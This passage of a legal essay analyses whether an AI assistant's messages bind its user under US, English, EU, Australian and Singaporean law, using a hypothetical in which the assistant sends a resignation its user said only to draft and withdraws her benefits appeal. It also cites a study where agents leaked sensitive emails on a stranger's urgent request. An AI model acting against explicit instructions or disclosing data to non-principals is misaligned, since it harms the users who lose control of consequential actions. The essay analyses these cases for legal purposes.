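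European proposals for consumer contracts treat this difference as important. The University of Reading's seminar presentation *Algorithmic Contracts ADM Readiness Consumer Law* (2023) starts from the principle that a digital assistant's actions are the consumer's. In return, it requires designers to let the consumer set limits, halt a contract, and suspend or disconnect the assistant. Gmail has no draft-only permission, which would make such limits hard to guarantee. The European Law Institute went further in its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, the institute's report on a discussion of the rules, article 22 limits attribution of the assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. At that event, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University,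 worried about fairness to traders. Her concern is serious, because a small shop that ships goods to a consumer has no more control over the assistant than the consumer does, and probably less.

### The withdrawn appeal

These laws were written mainly for buying and selling, and they fit Dana's benefits appeal poorly. UETA also covers governmental affairs, so it probably applies if a state agency runs the programme. A federal agency would follow federal law. Dana has presumably agreed to deal with the agency electronically by using its website. The agency can point to the use of her correct password as evidence that the withdrawal was her act. But she had given the assistant that password, so its use proves little about whether she approved the withdrawal. Even if a court attributes the withdrawal to her, section 9 leaves its effect to other law.

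Section 14 does not help the agency, because withdrawing an appeal does not form a contract. The UNCITRAL rules also cover only contracts. E-SIGN covers transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and a benefits appeal may not be one. E-SIGN generally does not require anyone to accept electronic records, but it makes an exception for government agencies when the record is not a contract to which they are a party. An agency that has to accept electronic withdrawals must still decide whether the claimant made a particular withdrawal.

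The right to undo an error comes closer to helping Dana here than with her resignation. A website that closes a file without an official reading the form is another person's electronic agent, like the online bookseller's site in the commissioners' examples. She found out the next morning, could notify the agency at once and had received nothing to return. But the assistant, not Dana, made the error, and UETA's definition of an automated transaction refers to forming contracts, performing them and fulfilling obligations, none of which clearly describes dropping an appeal. If the site displayed an "Are you sure?" page, that would also defeat her claim, because the agency would have provided a chance to correct the error, even though only the assistant saw the page.

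The outcome then depends on the rules of the benefits programme. If they require a claimant to withdraw knowingly, or allow an official to reopen a file for good cause, Dana may get her appeal back even if UETA attributes the withdrawal to her. If they make any withdrawal through a claimant's account final, little in UETA will override them.

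## The view that the recipient's reasonable belief decides

If Dana had employed a human assistant who sent her resignation against her orders, a court would ask what she had led her employer to believe about him, rather than treat him as a tool. Some lawyers would ask the same question about AI agents. On this view, a message from an account holder's address binds her only if the recipient reasonably relied on something she had said or done.

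### Actual and apparent authority

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the standard US summary of the law on legal agents. Its main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Judges often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute.

Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority to take an action if he reasonably believes, from what his principal has said or done, that she wants him to take it. If Dana had told a human assistant to draft the email but not send it, he could not reasonably believe that she wanted it sent. He would have a better argument for actual authority if she had written "let's get these out of the way today". But *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that an agent sometimes has to ask what an instruction means, and the assistant probably should have asked before ending someone's employment because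 of that remark.

Under section 2.03, an agent "or other actor" has apparent authority to bind the principal if the third party reasonably believes he has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations, meaning her words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) gives examples set in a gas station. Richard, the owner, doesn't allow his employee Paul to sell air fresheners, but tells a customer that Paul can help her with anything she needs. If Paul sells her two air fresheners, the sale probably binds Richard, but a sale of the station and its land probably wouldn't, because few people would think a shop attendant could make it. Jake doesn't work there, but he bought the same uniform online. A customer may reasonably take him for an employee, but his sales don't bind Richard, because Richard did nothing to cause that belief.

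A restriction that the principal keeps private does not count against the third party. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), in which a record company hired singers for live recitals to demonstrate how accurate its recordings were. The company had told its agent to make the singers' pay depend on each recital's revenue. The agent instead promised to pay them unconditionally, as was usual for recitals, and the court held the company liable because the singers had no reason to suspect the restriction. Dana's instruction not to send was just as private, and she could not have relied on it if she had put a human assistant in charge of her dealings with her employer.

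Two related doctrines can bind a person whose agent had no actual authority:

- Estoppel, under section 2.05, does not require a manifestation. It protects a third party who justifiably changed its position, to its cost, because it believed a transaction was on someone's account. That person is liable if she caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or if she knew about it and took no reasonable steps to correct it.
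- Ratification is later acceptance. Under Texas law, as vLex's *Chapter 3-11 Agency Actions* summarises it, a principal ratifies an unauthorized contract by approving it in words or conduct, with full knowledge of the facts and the intention of making it valid.

These rules don't cover acts that a person must perform herself. Under section 3.04, an agent's performance of such an act doesn't count as hers. An employee can usually have someone else deliver her resignation, but a benefits programme might require the claimant to withdraw an appeal in person. If Dana's programme did, the agency's belief in her assistant's authority would not make the withdrawal effective.

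### The case for using these rules

Agency law has long dealt with cases where one of two honest people must bear a loss. Alexi's *Contract Formation The Principal and the Third Party* offers two reasons for placing the risk of an agent's default on the principal. The principal was better able to check whether the agent was trustworthy, and the loss is arguably a cost of her enterprise. The first reason applies to Dana, who could have tested her assistant. The second applies better to a business than to an employee managing her own correspondence.

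In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) share the worry behind the strict view, that people could keep the contracts that suited them and disown the rest. Apparent authority addresses this worry by holding people to a contract, but only if the recipient reasonably believed the agent had authority to make it.

DeMott adds that a third party usually can't prove what a principal told her agent in private, and that a principal who regrets a deal may falsely deny that she authorized it. Apparent authority lets the third party win without that proof. The same problem would arise with AI agents. An employee who resigned in anger could claim the next day that her AI assistant had sent the resignation without her authorization, and only she and the assistant's supplier would have the record of the conversation that showed otherwise.

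In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts should apply apparent authority to customer-service chatbots, and can do so without treating AI as a legal person or expanding agency law. A business chooses to use a chatbot, controls how it operates and puts its own brand on it, while a customer cannot tell which of its promises the business has authorized. In her view, a standard disclaimer should not free the business from liability. She answers the objection that liability would discourage innovation by arguing that businesses would make their chatbots more accurate and keep people involved in reviewing them.

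Hinojosa's opening example, from a Reddit post, shows a limit of the doctrine. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to offer larger and larger discounts. When the discount reached 80%, the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled it and refunded the deposit. Someone who has bargained with a chatbot for an hour to get 80% off can hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the owner had agreed. Hinojosa also relies on *Moffatt*, which was not decided on apparent authority.

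Chatbots are also an easier case than Dana's assistant, because the business itself presents the chatbot to its customers, and they know they are dealing with it. Dana's employer does not know her assistant exists.

### Whether software can be a legal agent

Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement takes the same position in a comment to section 1.04, which Kolt quotes: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, explains that a legal agent must be a person, able to hold rights and owe obligations. She compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, agency law treats its user like the user of any other faulty equipment.

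This leaves Dana worse off than if she had hired a person. A human assistant who disobeyed her would bind her only through apparent authority, estoppel or ratification. If a program acts against her instructions, DeMott would call it a malfunction of Dana's own equipment, which leads back to the strict view that the account holder is bound. In a dispute, Dana might therefore argue that the program was her legal agent, while her employer might argue that it was only her equipment.

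DeMott was writing in 2006 about programs that transacted within limits set in their code. Kolt acknowledges an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents, but he points out that the Restatement's words "at present" leave room for change and that it cites only one article in support. Among the scholars he cites, Scherer argues that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to act directly against instructions. Bellia argues that a relationship between a user and a program would not be recognisable as one between principal and agent. Chopra and White argue that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

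Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that agency law stops being useful when AI systems are hardest to control, because a principal isn't liable for acts beyond her agent's actual or apparent authority. His objection is strong when an AI agent injures a bystander, because the bystander had no belief about the agent's authority. It is weaker for messages, because apparent authority exists to protect recipients when the agent who wrote to them has exceeded its instructions.

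Section 2.03 covers an agent "or other actor", so a person can have apparent authority without being an agent. Apparent authority also does not depend on the actor's consent. A court could therefore accept Desai and Riedl's objection that software cannot agree to serve as an agent and still ask what the recipient reasonably believed. But it would have to decide that a program can be an "actor", a word the drafters probably meant for people and organisations.

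Another possibility is to treat the company behind the assistant as the legal agent. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that only the provider, not its code, can hold or exceed delegated authority. He is writing about Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose assistant shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, "with the help of the Assistant". The case concerned a computer-crime statute and an assistant that ran on the user's own machine. Wu would presume that a provider shares its user's permission while its assistant carries out her errand, until the provider starts pursuing its own aims. Dana's assistant fits neither situation well, because it disobeyed her without benefiting its provider.

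Much of the recent scholarship uses agency law for purposes other than deciding whom a message binds. Kolt says he is not examining its direct legal application, but using it as an analytic lens to identify problems that users have with AI agents: the agent may know things they don't, has discretion, may serve someone else's interests, and may pass work to other agents. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties may not work on software. When harm occurs, he would divide liability among developers, deployers and users according to how well each could have prevented it and what resources each has to put it right. By that test, the supplier of Dana's assistant might bear more of the loss than Dana or her employer, regardless of which of the two would win under the law of authority.

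Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to engineering for much of the solution. An online shop receives orders from other programs through an application programming interface (API), and it can reject a request that lacks the required details or credentials. Card companies and shopping platforms also protect buyers when something goes wrong. Desai and Riedl's argument is persuasive for shopping, but Dana's employer receives resignations in an ordinary inbox, which accepts any text, and buyer protections can't reverse a resignation.

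Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, are more sceptical of the analogy. They argue that it is unclear who the principal is, because the model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. They also argue that AI agents can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that the law imposes on human agents, and that the threat of liability can't deter them. In one study they cite, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner made an urgent-sounding request.

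These failings matter most between Dana and the companies behind her assistant, and less to her employer, which has no doubt about whose resignation it received. Cheong and colleagues themselves observe that AI agents make commitments that third parties rely on, and apparent authority exists to protect that reliance.

### An agent the recipient has never heard of

A greater obstacle is that apparent authority requires the recipient to believe that one person may act for another, but Dana's employer believes Dana wrote the email herself.

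Agency law has rules for a hidden principal. If an agent buys goods without revealing that he is acting for someone else, the seller is relying on the agent's ability to pay, and Desai and Riedl explain that the agent becomes a party to the contract. Dana's case is the reverse, because her employer knows the principal but doesn't know there is an agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, discusses a similar arrangement in which a program updates its user's blog and "ghosts" under the user's name. The paper says this involves no agency relationship.

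FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* explains why the mistake is easy to make. In an ordinary online purchase, the person who logs in also chooses the goods and decides to buy them, so identity, authority and intent coincide. An AI agent separates them, but Dana's employer saw the right address and inferred authority and intent from it.

A court could stretch the doctrine by reasoning that anyone who believes Dana wrote the email must also believe that its sender had the power to resign for her. *Delegating to Machines*, a slide presentation, similarly suggests that a merchant may reasonably believe an agent has authority to make a purchase because of the route by which the request arrived. That might make the belief reasonable, but the belief must also be traceable to a manifestation by Dana that the actor had authority. Dana approved a consent screen when she connected her assistant to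 Gmail, but her employer never saw it, so her approval cannot be the source of the employer's belief.

She did give her employer the email address, and that conduct toward the employer implied that messages from the address would be hers. The closest precedent is *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006), which DeMott describes. Albert Arillotta emailed CSX from an address ending in recoveryexpress.com about buying old railcars for scrap. He collected the railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. He held no position at Recovery Express, but the company shared its offices with his business and had given him the address. His business no longer existed by the time CSX sued, so CSX tried to hold Recovery Express to the deal. The court refused, reasoning that if an email address were enough, even a night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president.

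DeMott reads the case as holding that the address was a manifestation but revealed too little about what Arillotta could do. She compares it to a business card without a job title. Dana's employer has a better argument than CSX, because a personal Gmail address normally belongs to one person and Dana has the power to resign. But these facts make it more reasonable to believe that Dana herself sent the message, which is not a belief about an agent's authority.

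Section 2.06 may offer the employer a closer analogy. It prevents a hidden principal from relying on instructions that reduce her agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably have assumed if it had known about her. A court could adapt this rule to a hidden agent by asking what the employer would have assumed if it had known that Dana used an email assistant. The employer might well have assumed that the assistant could arrange meetings and send documents, but probably not that it could end her employment. The analogy would protect recipients of routine messages but do little for recipients of consequential ones.

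The rules on impersonation start from the recipient's actual mistake, which is about who wrote the message. A forged signature generally does not bind the person whose name was forged, unless she later adopts it or her own carelessness contributed to the forgery. Jake in his uniform is an impersonator, and so is a thief who breaks into an email account. Dana's assistant is different, because she gave it access. In a closer example, Richard gives Jake a uniform to mend and Jake wears it behind the counter. Richard never suggested that Jake worked for him, but a customer could fairly ask why Richard had let Jake have the uniform.

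That question belongs to estoppel, which fits Dana's case better than apparent authority does because Section 2.05 requires no manifestation, only that the recipient believed the transaction was on her account. The fit is still imperfect, since the section refers to an "actor" who purports to act for someone, and the assistant wrote as Dana herself.

If a court accepted estoppel, much would depend on whether Dana had been careless. Her employer would argue that she gave a program full power to send email and relied on one sentence to restrain it. Dana would reply that Gmail has no permission that allows drafting but not sending, and that drafting is an ordinary use of such a product. Kolt cites a rule from another part of the Restatement that makes a principal liable for harm caused by her negligence in selecting or supervising an agent. A court might likewise look at Dana's selection and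 supervision of the assistant, asking whether it had ignored her instructions before and whether she had turned off an approval step. Without good figures on how often assistants disobey, the court would have trouble deciding what a careful user does.

### Four versions of Dana's resignation

In the original version, the employer knows nothing about the assistant, so apparent authority probably fails. Estoppel depends on whether Dana was careless and on what the employer did that afternoon. If another candidate has accepted her post, the employer has changed its position and will lose something whichever of them it keeps. If it can still withdraw the offer when she objects the next morning, it has lost very little, and the case for holding her to the email is weak. The consequences for Dana are also unclear. Open Casebook's *Estoppel* treats the transaction as binding, so she would lose her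 job, but section 2.05 refers only to liability, which might let a court make her pay the employer's wasted costs.

Suppose instead that the assistant has been requesting leave and filing expenses for months, and Dana has let those messages stand. If the employer knew that an assistant was sending them, it could infer authority from her acceptance. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a user who repeatedly allows an agent to perform a kind of task may also give it implied actual authority. Dana's instruction not to send the resignation would rule out actual authority for that message. But under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts as long as the recipient can reasonably believe in it, and the employer had not heard about the instruction. The employer's difficulty is that an assistant that files expenses does not appear to have the power to resign, just as Paul could sell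 air fresheners but not the land.

If the employer thought that Dana had written the earlier messages herself, those messages gave it no reason to believe that an assistant had authority to act for her. But they strengthen the case for estoppel, because she knew that her employer was treating the assistant's messages as her own and she did not correct the mistake. She could answer that she had no reason to correct it, because those messages reflected what she wanted.

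In the third version, the email ends with "Sent by Dana's AI assistant". The employer may now believe that someone or something is acting for Dana, which is the kind of belief apparent authority requires. However, as Open Casebook explains, an agent cannot create apparent authority by its own acts, so a label that the assistant added does not help the employer. If Dana had set up the label herself, it would be her manifestation, but it would show only that she had an assistant. After *CSX*, that is unlikely to be enough for something as serious as a resignation. A reasonable employer would ask her before accepting it, and one that didn't would also struggle to show that its reliance was justified for estoppel.

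The label therefore protects Dana at the employer's expense, which gives users and suppliers a reason to add one. Human agents have a different reason to be open, because an agent who conceals his principal can become liable on the contract himself. AI agents have no equivalent reason, since a program cannot become liable, and Riedl and Desai call this the "disclosure problem". The Future of Privacy Forum advises suppliers to consider how third parties will perceive their agents' actions, and mentions protocols that communicate the limits of an agent's authority. An employer that had received a notice limiting the assistant to routine correspondence would have almost no case.

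In the fourth version, Dana sees the employer's acceptance the next morning and says nothing for a week. A person can ratify an act by conduct, and Alexi cites the English case *Spiro v. Lintern* as an example. But Dana ratifies the resignation only if she knows the facts and intends to make it valid, and silence alone is weak evidence of intention. She may have been ill, or waiting for an explanation from the assistant's supplier. The employer's case would be much stronger if she stopped coming to work and collected her final pay. If she came to work as usual all week, her conduct would contradict the email.

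Estoppel can apply even if she accepted nothing. Once she knew that her employer believed she had resigned and might act on that belief, she had to take reasonable steps to correct it, and a short reply would have been enough. But her silence could only have caused what the employer did after she knew. She could be liable if it signed a contract with her replacement on the fourth day. If it had signed on the first afternoon, before she knew about the email, it would have to show that she had been careless in giving the assistant access to her account.

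## The view that a message counts only if the person meant it

This view starts from what the account holder meant, whereas apparent authority and estoppel start from what the recipient believed. Dana had not decided to resign, so on this view she has not resigned, however convincing the email looked to her employer.

### Acts that depend on a decision

This view is most persuasive for acts that give something up. When a customer's program orders goods, the supplier promises to deliver them and may already have shipped them. When Dana's assistant withdrew her appeal, she gained nothing, not even a promise from the agency. The only reason to close her file was that she no longer wanted to appeal, but she still did.

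US courts already tie some of these acts to a state of mind. In *Johnson v. Zerbst* (1938), a criminal case about the right to a lawyer, the Supreme Court described a waiver as the intentional giving up of a known right. Courts do not demand as much proof in every civil dispute, but the Tenth Circuit reasoned similarly in Bockhorst's insurance case, where State Farm could waive its right to refuse coverage only because it knew the facts. Dana, by contrast, did not know that her assistant had submitted anything.

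A sworn filing depends even more on the person. Someone who signs a declaration under penalty of perjury vouches for facts she knows or believes. If an assistant fills in the form and ticks the box, nobody has vouched for anything. The agency may reasonably believe the person swore to the facts, but that doesn't make the filing sworn, and a prosecutor could hardly charge her with lying in a statement she had never seen.

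Resignations are a harder case for this view, because the employer has to act on them by arranging cover and finding a successor. It can't plan if any employee may later say she didn't mean what she wrote. But supporters of the view can accept that an employee who writes and sends a resignation, hoping her manager will beg her to stay, has still resigned. They need only claim that a person must do something to resign. Dana asked for a draft, so she is more like someone who said nothing than someone who said words she didn't mean.

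### What counts as signing

Where a statute or contract requires a signature, intent is part of the definition. UETA and E-SIGN both define an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process, attached to or associated with a record, that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A typed name or a click can be enough, but only if someone meant it as a signature. Dana's assistant ended the resignation with "Dana". Her employer would argue that UETA attributes the assistant's acts to her, so its signature is hers. She would reply that attribution establishes who acted, and that the definition separately requires an intent to sign.

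The European Union's regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, sets three grades of signature:

- A basic electronic signature is data, attached to or associated with other data, that a person uses to sign. A typed name can qualify.
- An advanced signature must identify the signatory, be linked only to that person and reveal any later change to the document. The signatory must also be able, with a high level of confidence, to keep the means of signing under sole control.
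- A qualified signature is an advanced signature made with a certified device and backed by a certificate from a supervised provider. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

A court may not reject a basic signature merely because it is electronic or of a lower grade. The higher grades give better evidence that the signatory took part. If Dana could sign only by entering a code on her phone, and kept that code to herself, her assistant could not have signed for her. But if she had given the assistant the code, as she gave it her password for the benefits agency, the signature would have passed every technical check.

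Two English cases concern text that a computer adds to an email. In *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes* (2006), a creditor had asked a court to wind up Mehta's company. Mehta had an employee email the creditor's solicitors, offering his personal guarantee of £25,000 if the creditor would agree to adjourn the hearing. The creditor accepted by telephone. Under the Statute of Frauds 1677, a guarantee is enforceable only if the guarantor, or someone he has authorised, has signed a written record of it. Mehta's name did not appear in the text of the email, so the creditor relied on Mehta's email address, which the email system had inserted at the top, as his signature.

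Judge Pelling held that the address was not a signature. In his judgment, reprinted in Legal Guide's *Written Proof*, he compared the address to the number that a fax machine prints at the top of a page. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that initials or a pseudonym might have sufficed if the sender had inserted them to authenticate the message.

Mehta had plainly meant to make the offer, but he still escaped liability. Judge Pelling explained that the statute protects people from liability for informal communications, partly because they may not have given them enough thought. The same reason could justify requiring more than a plain email before ending someone's employment. But the statute also allows an authorised person to sign, and the judge accepted that an agent could do so by typing his principal's name. If Dana had authorised her assistant to sign for her, *Mehta* would be of little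 help to her.

In *Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (2019), the County Court at Manchester reached the opposite conclusion. Neighbours on Lake Windermere disputed access to a small plot with a jetty. Their solicitors agreed by telephone that one side would buy the plot for £175,000, and David Tear, the seller's solicitor, emailed the terms. A contract for land needs a signature from or on behalf of each party. Tear ended his email with "Many thanks", and Microsoft Outlook added his name, job title and firm because his firm had set it to do so for outgoing mail. The seller later tried to withdraw, arguing that Tear had not signed.

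Judge Pearce held that he had. Somebody had once consciously decided to set up the footer, and Tear knew it would appear. The judge found it hard to distinguish a name the sender types each time from one that appears under a general rule the sender has adopted. He added that the recipient could not tell which method the sender had used and had no reason to think the sender was unaware of the name.

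Dana's employer could make both of those last points about her email, but the rest of the reasoning fits her case badly. Tear wrote the message, had his client's authority to settle and sent it himself. The software added only his name. His earlier decision about the footer showed that he wanted his name on the emails he sent, which is different from approving any email a program might later write.

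A person who sets up a system can still intend the messages it sends, even if nobody reads them first. A landlord who sets a program to send a signed receipt whenever a tenant pays has decided what each receipt will say and when it will go out. The case for finding intention weakens as the arrangement becomes more open-ended. Dana connected a general-purpose assistant to her mailbox, which is very weak evidence that she wanted to resign on a particular afternoon, and she told it not to send the message.

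Many resignations need no signature. Dana's argument could succeed if her contract requires signed notice. If it requires only notice, or doesn't address the point, she has to show that her intention matters for some other reason.

### How the words reasonably appeared

The main obstacle to this view is the objective theory of contract, under which a court judges what a person intended by how her words and conduct would have appeared to a reasonable person in the recipient's position. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over automated trading, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) warned of "intolerable uncertainty" if people could escape apparent agreements by asserting private mistakes. Applied strictly, the theory makes Dana's instruction to her assistant irrelevant because her employer never saw it.

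Courts apply the theory to resignations too, but they ask another question that could help her. The leading English decision is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023). Omar supervised sessions at a legal advice centre. In February 2020, when his manager asked about his holiday dates, he swore at her and resigned. By the employer's account, he had already resigned twice that month, and each time she had told him to calm down. Two days later, the chief executive told him that the manager could no longer work with him and that his resignation would stand. He agreed to put the resignation in writing, but instead emailed a retraction.

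An employment tribunal held that he had resigned. Judge Stout allowed his appeal and ordered a fresh hearing because the tribunal had made too few findings about what happened. She also restated the rule that an employee who has given notice can't take it back without the employer's agreement. But for the notice to count, it must be apparent to a reasonable bystander in the employer's position that the employee used words of resignation and that the resignation was "really intended". A resignation is "really intended" if the employee seemed genuinely to want to resign and to be in his right mind.

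A speaker's private intention does not count, whether it helps or hurts their case. Omar had accepted that he meant to resign when he spoke, and Judge Stout held that this did not defeat his claim. The employer's own understanding does not decide the matter either. If it did, she reasoned, an employer could use hasty words to get rid of someone it could not fairly dismiss. The UK Labour Law Blog (2024) called her judgment "comprehensive and learned", and in *Tony Nixon v Burslem Snooker Hall Ltd* the Employment Tribunal later treated it as the leading authority on ambiguous resignations.

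Dana's email plainly contains words of resignation, so her case would depend on whether they seemed really intended. The same test applies to written notices, but Judge Stout observed that writing normally indicates thought and care. That inference is weaker when software can produce a courteous resignation in seconds. A court might therefore give less weight to writing as more people learn how agents behave. For now, an ordinary-looking email from an employee's usual address would probably still seem deliberate.

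Her employer would rely on *Willoughby v CF Capital* (2011). A manager wrote to Ms Willoughby ending her employment because he thought she would become self-employed, which she had not agreed to do. The company tried to take the letter back as soon as she objected, but the Court of Appeal held that it had taken effect. The letter might have surprised her, but she was not entitled to ignore its plain meaning, and the company could not withdraw it without her consent.

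The company had conceded, however, that it intended the letter to dismiss her, whereas Dana had not seen the email and so intended nothing by it. The Court of Appeal also said that a recipient should sometimes wait before acting, because the sender may be able to show that "his mind was not in tune with his words". Dana can show that more clearly than most people in the older cases could, because she has a written instruction not to send.

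But her employer did not have that instruction when the email arrived. Judge Stout allows a tribunal to consider later events if they help show whether the resignation seemed really intended at the time, though she expects such evidence to lose value as time passes. Dana protested the next morning, so her protest would be good evidence. A tribunal could accept all of it and still find that nothing in the email itself would have made a reasonable employer hesitate.

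These cases also may not apply to Dana. They involve people who were angry, ill, immature or under pressure, but who had all spoken or written the disputed words themselves. A tribunal would first have to decide whether Dana "used" any words, which is again the question of attribution. If it decided that she had not, she would not need to prove that she did not mean them.

### What an employer has to do about a doubt

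Shahin Tavassoli's case produced the main Australian statement of the rule. She had worked for the aged-care provider Bupa, or its predecessors, since 2003. According to the National Retail Association's summary, she resigned with four weeks' notice to avoid an investigation, then resigned with immediate effect when Bupa told her the investigation would continue. In *Ms Shahin Tavassoli v Bupa Aged Care Mosman* (2017), a Fair Work Commission commissioner found that Bupa's conduct had forced her out and ordered it to reinstate her and compensate her for lost income.

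In October 2017 a Full Bench of the commission held that he had been wrong to find that Bupa forced the resignation. But it recognised that an apparent resignation can be a dismissal even if the employer did not force it. An employee may resign in the heat of the moment, or in such distress or confusion that nobody could reasonably think she meant it. If the employer then treats the job as over without checking, after a reasonable time, that she really wants to leave, it may have dismissed her.

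The dispute shows how unpredictable this inquiry can be. A second commissioner took up the claim in the Fair Work Commission's *Bupa Aged Care Australia Pty Ltd v Shahin Tavassoli* (2018), and that decision led to another appeal. By May 2018, the commission had issued four decisions without a final resolution, according to Swaab's *Resigning from your employment can you withdraw your resignation latest developments*.

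English judges are more reluctant to say an employer must check. In *Willoughby*, the Court of Appeal thought the recipient of a heated resignation would be "well advised" to allow a cooling-off period. In *Omar*, Judge Stout criticised that wording because it came close to creating a duty. In her view, a tribunal should ask whether the employee resigned, not whether the employer did enough to find out. The practical advice is much the same, since an employer that doesn't ask risks having dismissed someone unfairly.

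How much an institution should ask depends on what it can see. Irwin Mitchell's *Employee who handed in her keys and said "I'm done"* (2023) describes a factory worker, Mrs Cope, whose words and returned keys did not amount to a resignation. The firm advises that employers must find out what an employee meant by ambiguous words before acting on them. Piper Alderman's *Commission clarifies law on constructive dismissals* is more cautious about emotional resignations. It tells employers to get advice before they reject a prompt attempt to withdraw one, but it doesn't recommend that they refuse such resignations or suggest a pause.

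Neither firm would expect much of Dana's employer on the first afternoon, because her email was neither ambiguous nor heated. That would change if the email arrived at three in the morning, gave the wrong job title or contradicted a plan she had agreed with her manager an hour earlier, or if the employer knew that she used an assistant. Judge Stout's bystander takes account of anything the parties knew or should have known that would affect how the words came across.

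In an Australian case that reached a Full Bench in 2025, a worker named Gourlay resigned during a mental health crisis. The next morning, someone told his employer about the crisis and asked whether he could take the resignation back. The Fair Work Commission recorded that the manager refused, saying that the company had already processed the resignation and the final payment, and that Gourlay had not been a reliable employee. An employer can usually reverse a processed payment. The manager's second reason had nothing to do with reliance on the resignation, and it illustrates the opportunism that Judge Stout had in mind.

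These cases matter most in countries where an employer needs a fair reason to dismiss someone. Most US employees work at will, so Dana's employer could usually accept that she had never resigned and then dismiss her anyway. She would still have a reason to argue that she hadn't resigned, because people who quit often can't claim unemployment benefits.

### An email the user sent herself

This view is at its weakest in the dispute at the online events company Run The World. Xuan Jiang, one of the company's founders, testified in April 2026 that she had asked ChatGPT to draft an email refusing a buyout. The draft included a statement that she was stepping down. She sent it, and the company relies on it as her resignation.

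ChatGPT only drafted the email, and Jiang sent it herself, so treating it as hers requires no theory of electronic agents or apparent authority. Her case resembles that of an executive who signs a letter containing her secretary's mistake. English courts have held at least since *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934) that a person who signs a contract is generally bound by it even if she hasn't read it, unless there was fraud or misrepresentation. A court could reason the same way about someone who presses Send, since otherwise any sender could blame a chatbot for a sentence she later regretted.

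Jiang's better argument is about how the recipients would have understood the email. If she was replying to a buyout offer from the company, her colleagues knew the context, and a reasonable reader might wonder why someone rejecting a buyout would also give up her position for nothing. Under the approach in *Omar*, such context can affect whether the words seemed really intended. *Omar* would not bind an American court, but its approach reflects widely shared contract principles. It could also matter whether "stepping down" meant immediately or later, since a statement that a person plans to resign is not yet a resignation.

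Her prompt to ChatGPT is much less useful to her. If it asked for a refusal, it would support her account of what she had wanted, but the company could not see the prompt when it read the email. The prompt might even hurt her by showing that she knew what the email was supposed to say and could have checked the draft against it. A quick correction would help her more, because the company would have known what she meant before it had done much in reliance on the email.

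Dana's position is stronger than Jiang's. Software chose the words in both cases, but Jiang then decided to send them, while Dana had no opportunity to read the final message before it went out.

### Whose knowledge counts when a program acts

The doctrine of unilateral mistake can still release a sender if the other side knew of the error. Applying it becomes complicated when software handles the transaction and no person on either side is paying attention.

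*Quoine v B2C2* arose in that way. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through its own program, which placed about 98% of the standing offers. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. Offers gradually ran out. The exchange's software then calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

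The best price came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its program normally worked out a price from the offers on the exchange. If it found too few offers, it used a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which its designer, Maxime Boonen, had chosen in advance. The two systems made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

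Quoine argued that a mistake made the trades invalid. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But neither B2C2 nor the two traders knew about the trades until after they had happened.

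The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether Boonen, the programmer, had set the fallback price when he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The relevant period ran from the programming until the contract, so a person who discovered the problem after writing the program and left it running could not plead ignorance. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. It added that the traders had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

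That last point is awkward for Dana, because she too assumed that a system would work properly, and her employer had no part in its failure. She could answer that the traders had agreed to let programs make contracts for them without reviewing them first, whereas she had asked to review the message before it was sent. The majority also said that the parties had accepted what their programs did, at least while the programs stayed within their set parameters. An assistant that sends a message after its user has told it not to is arguably outside those parameters.

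Judge Mance dissented, writing that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen's own reaction showed what that was, because he emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Judge Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades because both sides recognised the error at once and undoing them would have harmed neither B2C2 nor any outsider.

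Even this approach would help Dana only partly. Anyone who sees a price 250 times too high can tell it is a mistake, but a resignation contains no such clue, so she would have to persuade a court to assume that the reasonable employer also knew about her instruction to the assistant. The dissent would help her most for the period after she complains. If the employer believes her and has not yet given her job to anyone else, it can undo the mistake without loss, which was the situation that troubled Judge Mance.

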